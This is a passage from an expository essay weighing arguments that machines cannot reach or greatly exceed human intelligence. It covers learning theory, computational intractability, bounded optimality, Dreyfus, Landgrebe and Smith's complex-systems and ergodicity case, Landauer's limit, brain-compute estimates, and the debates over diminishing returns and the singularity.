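Suppose the learner considers only conjunctions, which are rules like "edible if it has a ring and does not have white gills". For each of the 20 questions, a rule can require a yes, require a no or leave the question out, so there are 3²⁰ such rules, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of 3²⁰ is about 22, so the formula gives 250 examples. A learner with no such restriction has to consider every way of dividing the 1,048,576 possible sets of answers into edible and inedible. There are 2 to the power 1,048,576 of these rules, and the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, seven times the number of possible sets of answers.

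| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 3²⁰ | 250 |
| Parities (see below) | 2²⁰ | 169 |
| Any rule at all | 2 to the power 1,048,576 | about 7.3 million |

The formula gives a number of examples that is always enough, though fewer may do. But a cleverer method won't help the unrestricted learner. If the rule is arbitrary, the mushrooms it has seen give it no information about the others, so it can only guess at those. If all sets of answers are equally likely, half its guesses will be right on average, so it must have seen about 80% of the mushrooms to be right 90% of the time.

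The preference for conjunctions is an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some explanations of the data over others. The no-free-lunch theorems show that no inductive bias is best for every problem. For every rule that makes a learner's guess about an unseen mushroom correct, another rule fits the same examples and makes the guess wrong. All learners therefore do equally badly on unseen cases, averaged over all possible rules. A learner does well in practice when its bias suits the problems it is given.

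The Ingenia theorem is about computation, and a learner can have plenty of examples but no quick way to use them. Conjunctions take few examples and little computation to learn. The learner writes down all 20 answers for the first edible mushroom and crosses out any that a later edible mushroom contradicts. With 250 examples, this takes at most 5,000 comparisons.

Parities show that a problem can be a dead end for one learning method but simple for another with a more suitable bias. Suppose somebody has secretly chosen some of the 20 questions, and a mushroom is edible when the number of yes answers to those questions is odd. There are only 2²⁰ such rules, so 169 examples are enough. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a version of this as a game. One player chooses the secret set of questions, and the other must commit in advance to a neural network and a way of training it by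 gradient descent. A guess containing most of the right questions predicts no better than a coin toss, so gradient descent gets almost no sign that it is close. But school algebra solves the problem easily. Each example is an equation about which questions are in the set, and with 200 questions a computer can solve the equations in roughly 200³, or 8 million, steps. This works only if the examples contain no errors.

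Real learning problems have structure too. The networks that first did well on ImageNet were convolutional, which means they look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. This bias suits photographs because an ear looks much the same on the left as on the right. Human behaviour also follows patterns. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly obey grammar, and people in a queue tend to stay in it. The theorem does not address whether these patterns make human behaviour learnable as a whole, which is an empirical question.

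Children provide some evidence that the right inductive bias can make learning human thought manageable. A child sees a tiny fraction of the situations a person could face, yet grows into an adult who behaves like a human being in new ones. So at least one such bias exists, the one built into a baby's brain. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that brain, and Guerzhoy concedes that engineers may never find a bias that works as well. He claims only that nobody has proved they can't.

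### Ideal reasoning is too hard for people too

Another version of the argument is about reasoning instead of learning. A perfectly rational thinker would notice every contradiction among its beliefs and always choose the best plan. Checking whether a set of beliefs can all be true is the party problem again, with beliefs in place of conditions, so it is NP-hard. Planning is no easier. For example, no known method for finding the shortest route that covers a list of errands stays fast in the worst case as the list grows.

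The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related argument about the frame problem, the problem of working out which beliefs a new event affects. When you hear that a bridge has closed, you have to reconsider your route to work but not your opinion of Beethoven, and you somehow know this without going through all your opinions. As Guerzhoy notes, the frame problem is intractable in general, but Fodor does not claim that people always solve it exactly. If people don't always solve it exactly, a machine doesn't have to do so to match human rationality.

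The same reply applies to all these problems. Brains are physical systems with limited time and a limited number of neurons, so whatever people do when they reason must be something that limited hardware can do in time. Cognitive scientists call this the tractable cognition thesis, which van Rooij helped develop. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that a process that required more particles than the universe contains, and millions of years to finish, could not be how people think. Intractability is therefore a poor way to separate people from machines.

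Mathematical research is a good test because it includes some of the hardest reasoning people do. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, Dean and Naibo (2024) argue that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers because finding proofs is inherently hard for any computational system. They say it is hard for people for essentially the same reason. If they are right, machines will not make mathematics routine, but this difficulty gives human mathematicians no advantage over machines.

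People also can't easily teach a machine to solve the hard cases by example. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) shows that any polynomial-time process for generating examples of an NP-hard yes-or-no task produces examples of an easier task, if a widely believed conjecture (NP ≠ coNP) is true. Whoever makes the examples has to know the answers. You can write party puzzles that have a solution by choosing the guests first and then inventing conditions that fit them. To write a puzzle that certainly has no solution, you need to build in a contradiction you can recognise. Puzzles whose answers nobody can work out never reach the training set. This limits how close a machine could get to ideal reasoning by imitation, but the people it imitates can't solve those puzzles reliably either.

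People cope by accepting answers that are good enough. On a map where going direct is never longer than a detour, a simple method can quickly find a route through thousands of stops that is at most twice as long as the shortest one. But Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation cannot make reasoning with probabilities tractable in general. Where approximation fails, people and machines have to rely on the special structure of the situations they meet, and they will sometimes get things badly wrong.

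### Bounded optimality

If nobody can reason ideally, we need another standard for reasoning well. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed looking for the best program for a given machine rather than the best action. They call a program bounded-optimal if it achieves the highest average score in a particular kind of environment among all the programs the machine can run. The score automatically takes thinking time into account, because the environment can change while the program runs.

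Russell and Subramanian illustrate this with a machine that sorts mail. In a version with invented figures, a letter arrives every two seconds, and the machine must choose a bin for it before the next one comes. A quick program takes one second and reads 80% of addresses correctly. A careful program takes three seconds and reads 95% correctly. The careful program never finishes in time, so the quick one is better despite its lower accuracy. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program takes 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice.

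A program is bounded optimal if no other program does better on the same machine, so every machine can run at least one. Finding one is harder, since the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some fixed factor, such as four, it would do at least as well as the best program on the original machine once the problems are complex enough.

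They show how to meet the looser standard even when the deadline is unknown, if a good program exists for each fixed deadline. The machine runs the program designed for one second, then the one for two seconds, then four, and so on, and keeps the latest result. If the deadline comes after the first second, the last program to finish was designed for more than a quarter of the time that has passed, so a machine four times as fast makes up for not knowing the deadline.

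Human beings probably fall short of bounded optimality as well. Someone who sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket would be better off with a slightly different mental habit, which the same brain could follow without any extra thinking. So engineers who want to match human rationality don't have to find the best program for their machine.

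## The argument that human behaviour cannot be modelled

Engineers need a program that behaves about as sensibly as a person, though they may not need the best one for their machine. Some critics say that no program can behave this way, because programs consist of rules or equations and human behaviour fits neither. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began making the argument about rules in the 1960s, and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith now make a similar one about equations.

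### Dreyfus on know-how

Dreyfus distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. A learner driver knows that she must press the clutch before changing gear, and may recite this to herself. A few years later she changes gear without thinking, and couldn't say exactly what her foot does. Dreyfus thought most intelligent behaviour is like the experienced driver's. In his view, people recognise a face or find the right thing to say without consulting rules, relying on a sense of the situation that comes from their goals, their bodies and their culture.

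This know-how is hard to write down because rules have exceptions that depend on the situation. "Stop at a red light" is a good rule unless a police officer waves you through. A programmer can add that exception, but it has its own exceptions, since the officer may be waving at somebody else. At some point people stop consulting rules and just see what to do. Dreyfus concluded that common sense depends on a background of know-how that nobody can turn into a complete list of facts and rules.

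Dreyfus criticised symbolic AI, the leading approach when he began writing. Its programmers stored facts as symbols and wrote explicit rules for reasoning with them. *Making a mind versus modelling the brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991), an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart and first published in 1988, compares this school with a rival that simulated networks of neurons. It describes the first school as using logic and treating problem solving as the model of intelligence, and the second as using statistics and treating learning as the model.

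Neural networks avoid much of Dreyfus's objection. Engineers train a network to recognise faces by giving it labelled photographs, so nobody has to write rules describing a face. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and whatever know-how the network has is in its numerical settings. In a later paper, Dreyfus himself argued that people store skills as dispositions to respond to situations, without any mental representation, and that simulated neural networks share crucial features of this arrangement.

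Dreyfus still thought that networks lacked a great deal. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that if the philosophers Heidegger and Wittgenstein are right, people are "much more holistic than neural nets", because intelligence needs purposes that come from a living organism and its culture. They concluded that networks had "a very long way to go", which does not mean that success is impossible. So if Dreyfus was right about rules, symbolic AI was a dead end, but learning from examples might still work.

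### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's objection also covers systems that learn. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. In outline, their case is:

1. A computer can produce a kind of behaviour only by running a mathematical model of it.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
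3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A neural network counts as a model here, because training produces a very long equation that turns inputs into outputs. If the third premise is true, it applies whether people write the equation or training finds it.

"Complex" has a technical meaning in this argument. Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists seven features that the book gives for complex systems. A complex system's parts change over time, and different kinds of parts interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on it at once, and a supply of energy stops it from settling down. Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so tiny initial differences can become large. It is also non-ergodic, a term explained below. The weather and the stock market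 are examples of complex systems.

Landgrebe and Smith allow that computers can imitate parts of such a system. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best possible imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the actual weather. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that going further would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

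### One gambler and the average gambler

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) presents the formal part of the case, which depends on ergodicity. The definition applies to a process that moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule *T*, and whose probability of being in any given set of states stays the same over time. Such a process is ergodic if every set of states that it can neither enter nor leave has probability 0 or 1. In other words, the possible states don't divide into separate regions that the process can never move between.

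In 1931 the mathematician George Birkhoff proved that two kinds of average agree for an ergodic process. Let *f* be some quantity that we can measure in each state, and let *x* be the starting state. Then for almost every *x*, as *n* grows,

(1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*T*ⁿ⁻¹*x*)] → E[*f*]

The left side is the average over one long history, and E[*f*] is the average over all possible states. For example, one person who rolls a die a thousand times gets about the same average as a thousand people who roll once each. Landgrebe and Smith call a process non-ergodic when the two averages differ, or when the average over one history never converges.

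They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Over many players, the average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But someone who keeps playing gets about as many losses as wins, and one of each multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, a loss of about 5%.

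| Rounds played, starting with £100 | Average over all players | Player with equal wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90 |
| 10 | £163 | £59 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | 52p |

A few extremely lucky players keep the average up. After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more money than they started with, so the average is a poor guide to what will probably happen to you.

### From the gamble to machine learning

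The formula for learning about mushrooms, in the previous section, assumed that future mushrooms would come from the same source as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith point out that machine learning relies on this assumption in general. Training looks for a function *f* with a low average error on *n* examples:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the right answer for input *x*ᵢ, and ℓ measures how bad the mistake is. Engineers also want a low error on future cases, which the standard theory guarantees only if the examples and the future cases come from the same fixed distribution, so that each kind of case keeps turning up as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith say that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future always includes cases that the training data did not cover, and the guarantee never holds.

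However, a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and another that does so 10% of the time. You draw one at random and toss it for ever. Averaged over many people doing this, half the tosses are heads, but your own long-run share will be either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet your coin's chance of landing heads never changes, and you can quickly learn which coin you have. If nine of the first ten tosses are heads, you are about 43 million times as likely to have the first coin as the second.

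Peters's gamble is also easy to learn, because the odds are the same in every round. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack such regularity. They may be right that human life keeps changing in ways no training data could cover, but non-ergodicity does not establish this, so the claim needs separate evidence.

### Universal approximation

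Supporters of neural networks sometimes answer with the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. It states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error above zero, some network with a single layer of units between input and output stays within that margin everywhere in the region. Roughly, each of these units can add a small step to the output, and enough small steps can follow any curve. So if human behaviour is a continuous function from situations to actions, some network can approximate it as closely as we like.

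Landgrebe and Smith reject this answer for three reasons. The theorem guarantees that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them. It covers only a bounded region, whereas people keep encountering situations outside any region chosen in advance. It also assumes a stable function to approximate, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that human behaviour is one.

The first ground is correct and is enough to show that the theorem does not prove human-level AI feasible. The third is weaker, because a function can take past events as part of its input. A person may answer the same question differently tomorrow, but usually because something has happened in between. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, had stressed that the next remark in a conversation depends on more than the last one. Language models can take this into account, because their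 input includes the earlier conversation, up to a maximum length.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

A more ambitious reply appeals to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, the claim that a computer can simulate any physical process. The physicist David Deutsch proposed it in 1985. He showed that a Turing machine cannot do this exactly for quantum systems, and he described a quantum computer that could. If the principle is true and the brain is a finite physical system, such a computer can simulate the brain.

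Landgrebe and Smith again give three grounds for rejecting the reply:

1. The principle is a conjecture, and physics offers only very incomplete models of nature.
2. A simulation needs the equations for the brain and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings that affect them. Nobody can obtain these.
3. Even an exact simulation would follow only one possible history of one brain. It would not predict an open world.

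They are right that the principle is unproven, and *Your Book Review*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also treats the matter as open. But their second argument weakens their conclusion. They say they don't claim the brain is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known, and they accept that their position is compatible with simulation in principle. This makes their claim one about feasibility, although they call human-level AI "mathematically impossible".

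The third ground is irrelevant to building a reasoning machine. A living person also follows only one possible history and can't predict an open world. A simulated brain with the same limits would still reason as well as the person.

The second ground gives good reason to doubt that engineers will ever copy a brain particle by particle, but that matters for human-level AI only if building it requires such a copy.

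### Does a rational machine need a model of a person?

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who say that the brain can respond suitably to a new situation without preparation. They therefore accept that a physical system can do what they think no computer will do. The brain also evolved without anyone understanding it, so intelligence can arise without a mathematical model.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that engineers are in a different position from evolution. They say that people can create intelligence without mathematics by having children, but that engineering a machine requires a model that predicts what the machine will do. Modern AI does not fit this description well, because engineers who train a large neural network understand the training procedure but often can't predict the network's answers without running it. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that the finished network is itself a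 model, and only a partial one, in which case the dispute is about how good a partial model has to be.

Reviewers have disagreed about whether the book settles this. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called the book "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI", his term for human-level AI. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and Smith's colleague at Buffalo, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect imitation of the brain, whereas a machine only has to come within the range of human ability. For example, they want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver has.

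Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument does not rely on perfection. They say that mathematics can't capture even a parrot solving a new problem while it looks for food, and that nobody knows how to imitate the parrot at any level of exactness. But the book's own definition of "adequate", quoted in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024), allows for approximation. Under this definition, a model is adequate if it meets a specified set of requirements, and it may depart from reality where this makes no difference to them. If the requirement is to behave as sensibly as a person, an approximate model might meet it. To rule that out, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every approximation leaves out something that sensible behaviour needs.

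Simon distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same type. Nobody can predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but computers can simulate storms that behave like hurricanes. Similarly, a machine with human reasoning ability is possible even if no machine could make every choice a particular person would make. Simon also mentions that people made music with the drum machines of the 1980s, although these could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

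He also asks what it means to say that people cope with complex systems. If it means mastering them, people don't cope, since they can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon next month and so pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, a machine with approximate models may be able to get by too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument he attacked is flawed, but denied making it in their book. In 2026, however, they again contrasted machines with brains, which they said respond well to non-ergodic processes, so they still need to explain what brains achieve with such processes that approximate models could not.

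Even if only something as complex as a brain can be intelligent, Simon doubts that this would exclude machines, because some programs seem complex in the relevant sense. In the Game of Life, a few simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off, but in general you have to run the program to see what patterns will appear. Landgrebe and Smith answer that its output only mimics some aspects of a complex system. It is harder to say this of Simon's other example, the small clusters of living nerve cells that laboratories can grow. These have the brain's kind of complexity whether or not a computer can, so machines built from them might have it too.

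The claim that no adequate model is possible also lacks a proof. Landgrebe and Smith compare it to Turing's result on the halting problem, but Rapaport points out that they offer no comparable derivation. They support the narrower claim that no known kind of mathematics can model a complex system. To extend this to every possible kind, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution would come. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

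### Working without a guarantee

Even if training data never match the future, a machine may still do well, though engineers can't guarantee it in advance.

Suppose the mushroom learner's rule is always wrong about one red species and right about every other mushroom. In a wood where the red species makes up 10% of the mushrooms, the rule is right 90% of the time. Where the species makes up 60%, the rule is right only 40% of the time, and where it makes up 1%, the rule is right 99% of the time. If the learner had found the true rule, it would be right in every wood. How much a change in conditions matters therefore depends on what the learner has learned, which engineers can investigate by testing it in new conditions.

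Machine learning systems can also keep learning. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith used spam filters as an example of a model that works only on data like its training data. Spammers change their tricks, and a filter that never changed would get worse. So engineers retrain filters on new messages, which works as long as the tricks don't change faster than the filters. People who move to a new country are in much the same position. Their old habits may not work there, and they make mistakes until they learn better.

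Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will be unable to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false, because most messages of twenty words or more are sequences that nobody has written before, and chatbots regularly reply to them sensibly. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, but they would have to say which situations count as new before seeing how machines handle them for the prediction to be testable.

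### Conversation and know-how after ChatGPT

In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith applied the argument to conversation. They described three "insurmountable hurdles" to training a machine to converse convincingly: no known type of mathematical model fits human dialogue, dialogue varies so much that nobody could collect enough examples, and people leave so much of what they mean unsaid that the words alone are not enough to learn from. At the time they could point to Siri and Alexa, which were poor at conversation.

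Landgrebe and Smith's book came out only a few months before ChatGPT, as Hastings (2024) notes in *In Our Own Image*. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject and often respond correctly to what people only imply. The available text was evidently enough for that. Landgrebe and Smith say nothing important has changed, because ChatGPT can only respond on matters its training material covers and is therefore still narrow AI. In 2019, however, they expected narrow AI to master dialogue only in "highly restricted contexts", and chatbots have gone well beyond that.

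In 2019 they claimed that no machine could master human dialogue "in its full generality". That claim has not been refuted, since chatbots still make strange mistakes, but people don't master dialogue in its full generality either.

The second edition of the book, published in 2025, adds an argument close to Dreyfus's. Landgrebe and Smith say that much of human behaviour depends on unconscious practical intelligence, and that nobody could ever supply suitable training data for it. Written text is a poor record of how to ride a bicycle. But a machine can also gather its own data, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself, and a robot can record what happens when it moves. It is not yet clear how much human know-how a machine could acquire this way.

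When others cite high test scores as evidence of general intelligence, Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of the tests are flawed, partly because answers have leaked into the training data. They concede that this does not prove their thesis, which is about every machine anyone could build. A flawed test only fails to show that a particular machine has some ability. They also acknowledge that models achieve more modest scores on tests designed to prevent such leaks. They expect tests with constantly renewed material to eventually show that machines cannot handle novelty.

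## Physical limits and diminishing returns above the human level

Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to stay below the human level. Other critics accept that machines may reach that level but doubt that they can go much further. Physics limits what a machine can compute. Brains are subject to the same physics, so the limit can't be below the human level for every possible machine, but it could be just above that level or far above it.

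### Signal speed and heat

No signal travels faster than light. The fastest human nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a small country could send messages across itself as quickly as a brain does.

A faster machine must be smaller for its parts to stay synchronised. If signals had to cross it in a millionth of the time, it could be only 45 centimetres across instead of 450 kilometres, and so many components in so little space would be hard to cool.

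Some of the heat is unavoidable. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, a 0 or a 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its disorder, or entropy, has fallen. By the second law of thermodynamics, disorder elsewhere must rise by at least as much, which happens when the cell heats its surroundings. The minimum heat for one bit is

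*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, or about room temperature, *E* is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which at this price would pay for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Physicists first confirmed the principle in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). They used a laser trap, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule Nanomagnetic Switch Supports Fundamental Limit of Computing*. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT (2026) measured the heat from a standard type of memory cell by tracking single electrons, and found that the cell released more than Landauer's minimum even when reset very slowly. The cell stores information in an unstable state and gives off extra heat when it settles into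 a stable one. Getting close to the limit will therefore take a different memory design.

### The brain's computation

In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do everything a brain does. His main method was to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, and each receives a signal about once every one to ten seconds, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to reproduce them all.

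Carlsmith also considered Moravec's approach of scaling up from the retina. Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10⁹ calculations a second, but recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight, partly because the networks may do far more arithmetic than necessary. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the matter, and that the right software "may be very hard to create".

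At 20 watts, Landauer's limit allows about 7 million times as many bit erasures a second as Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but a single FLOP can require many erasures. A computer that adds two arbitrary 32-bit numbers and keeps only the 32-bit answer discards at least 32 bits. Real chips discard far more, because they throw away intermediate results in thousands of tiny circuits. If each FLOP erased 1,000 bits, the limit would still allow 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 7,000 times Carlsmith's figure.

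Landauer's limit also doesn't apply to computation that erases nothing. *Computing study refutes famous claim that 'information is physical'* (2016) quotes the physicist Charles Bennett, who wrote that the limit applies to each bit a computer "erases or otherwise throws away". Bennett showed that a computer can avoid throwing bits away by keeping a record of every step, copying out the answer, and then running backwards to clear the record. Such reversible computers are not yet competitive with ordinary ones, so the limit remains a useful target for conventional designs. An article in APS Physics compares it to the Carnot limit on the efficiency of heat engines.

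Current hardware is far from the physical limit on energy efficiency. Nvidia's H100, which is widely used for AI, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 700 watts. Each operation uses about 240 million times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. The chip also uses 35 times as much power as a human brain for what may be a similar amount of computation.

This inefficiency matters less than it seems to. In the online discussion of *Brain efficiency*, its author supposes that a machine equivalent to one brain would use a kilowatt, and replies that human labour costs far more than energy. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine's electricity would cost 15 cents an hour. Energy could still limit the number and size of such machines.

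### Constraints on brains

Several limits on human thought come from biology and don't apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but a computer can fill a warehouse. The brain uses about a fifth of a resting body's energy, and for most of human history people had to find that energy as food. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Neurons are also slow, firing about once a second or less on average in Carlsmith's estimate, and some of the brain's chemical signals have to drift through the fluid between cells. Transistors can switch billions of times a second. When a person dies, most of what they have learned is lost, but engineers can copy a trained network exactly.

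Speed and size alone do not produce intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) borrows the writer Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that would be unlikely to play chess even if it thought faster. This is a good reply to anyone who expects faster chips to lift machines to the human level, but it is less relevant once a machine has reached that level. A machine that reasoned exactly like a good engineer, but a thousand times faster, would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Even if no mind could be cleverer than a person, a group of such machines could do far more than any person.

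### Walsh's arguments about self-improvement

Walsh was arguing against a more dramatic prediction, the "technological singularity". He defined this as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence begins to grow exponentially, soon exceeding ours by orders of magnitude. He expected AI to surpass people within decades, but thought we might have to program much of it "painfully ourselves".

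He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving yourself. People find it much easier to get better at chess than to get better at learning in general. In 2016 he noted that programs had become excellent at recognising speech without improving the learning methods behind them. He also sees no reason for human intelligence to be a tipping point. People may not be clever enough to design a machine that can improve itself, and a machine somewhat cleverer than us may not be either.

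Walsh's mathematical argument from diminishing returns is that a machine might improve itself forever and still stay below a fixed level. Suppose its ability starts at 100, the first redesign adds 50, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Its ability then rises to 150, 175 and 187.5, but never reaches 200.

Whether there is a ceiling depends on how quickly the gains from successive redesigns shrink. If the redesigns add 100/2, 100/3, 100/4 and so on, each gain is smaller than the last, but the total eventually passes any level you choose.

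| Redesigns completed | Each gain is half the last | Gains of 100/2, 100/3, 100/4, … |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 175 | 183 |
| 3 | 187.5 | 208 |
| 10 | 199.9 | 302 |
| 100 | just under 200 | 520 |

If the gains from each redesign shrink at the slower rate, the machine's ability has no ceiling, though reaching 1,000 would take more than 12,000 redesigns. After two redesigns, this machine is hard to tell apart from the one whose gains shrink faster. Evidence that progress is getting harder is therefore not enough to show that it will stop.

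Walsh also suggests that intelligence itself may have limits. Physical laws will restrict any thinking machine, though he expects electronic machines to have much higher limits than brains. Other limits may emerge from complexity, and Dunbar's number is an example. An observed link between brain size and group size in primates implies that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Some problems are also undecidable or take exponentially long to solve, so many of them will remain out of reach even with faster hardware.

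Walsh says there is no reason to think that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to think that the limit is far above us. The second claim seems too pessimistic. Skull size, food supply and slow neurons constrained human brains, but they don't constrain intelligence in general. It would be a coincidence if they had stopped us just below a limit that applies to everything. Computational complexity doesn't set a limit near the human level either, since it constrains people too.

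The evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) proposes a further limit in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*. His law is that whatever makes a program intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others, so there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence. The no-free-lunch theorems give a similar result for learning. But Tooby thinks the human mind overcomes this limit by combining many programs with different specialities, and engineers can do the same. He adds that evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. His law makes a general thinker harder to build, but it doesn't imply that the human mind is already the best possible combination.

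### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He doubts that they would then improve themselves fast enough, for long enough, to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that supporters of this extreme claim have not provided the strong evidence it needs, but he does not claim that such growth is physically impossible.

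Thorstad criticises a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He points out that growth curves often flatten. A 1960 paper extended the trend in world population and got an infinite number of people by 2026.

Growth may flatten because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, a trend known as Moore's law, only because the industry added more money and people as its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same difficulty, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

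But the history of Moore's law also shows that progress can stay rapid for decades while ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work. For example, if every improvement takes twice as much work as the last but four times as many researchers are available, it arrives in half the time. Human researchers take decades to raise and educate, whereas copying a machine that can do research takes only as long as obtaining more computers.

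Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Studies of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds implausible.

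However, whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo system, a player with a 400-point rating lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score about 100. A steady rise in rating is thus linear in Elo points but exponential in the ratio of points scored. Walsh makes a similar point about intelligence, noting that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. So Thorstad's evidence shows that improvement takes rapidly growing amounts of computing power, but not that the improvement is small.

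Chalmers also argued that small gains matter. He supposed that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. He thought that, in general, a 10% increase in intelligence would lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation's intelligence by more than 10%. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did. The example makes it plausible that a modest lead over people could have large effects, but it is poor evidence that each generation of machines would produce a larger gain in the next.

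### Chaos and slow experiments

Performance on some tasks is limited by the world rather than by the intelligence of whoever studies it. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would then extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measuring it a million times more precisely would extend them by about 40 days. Real forecasts gain less than this, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Exponential error growth helps explain why exponentially more computing power has brought only linear gains in weather forecasting.

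This limit on prediction applies to both people and machines, but a machine could still do better than a person by detecting a change in the weather sooner and adjusting its plans faster.

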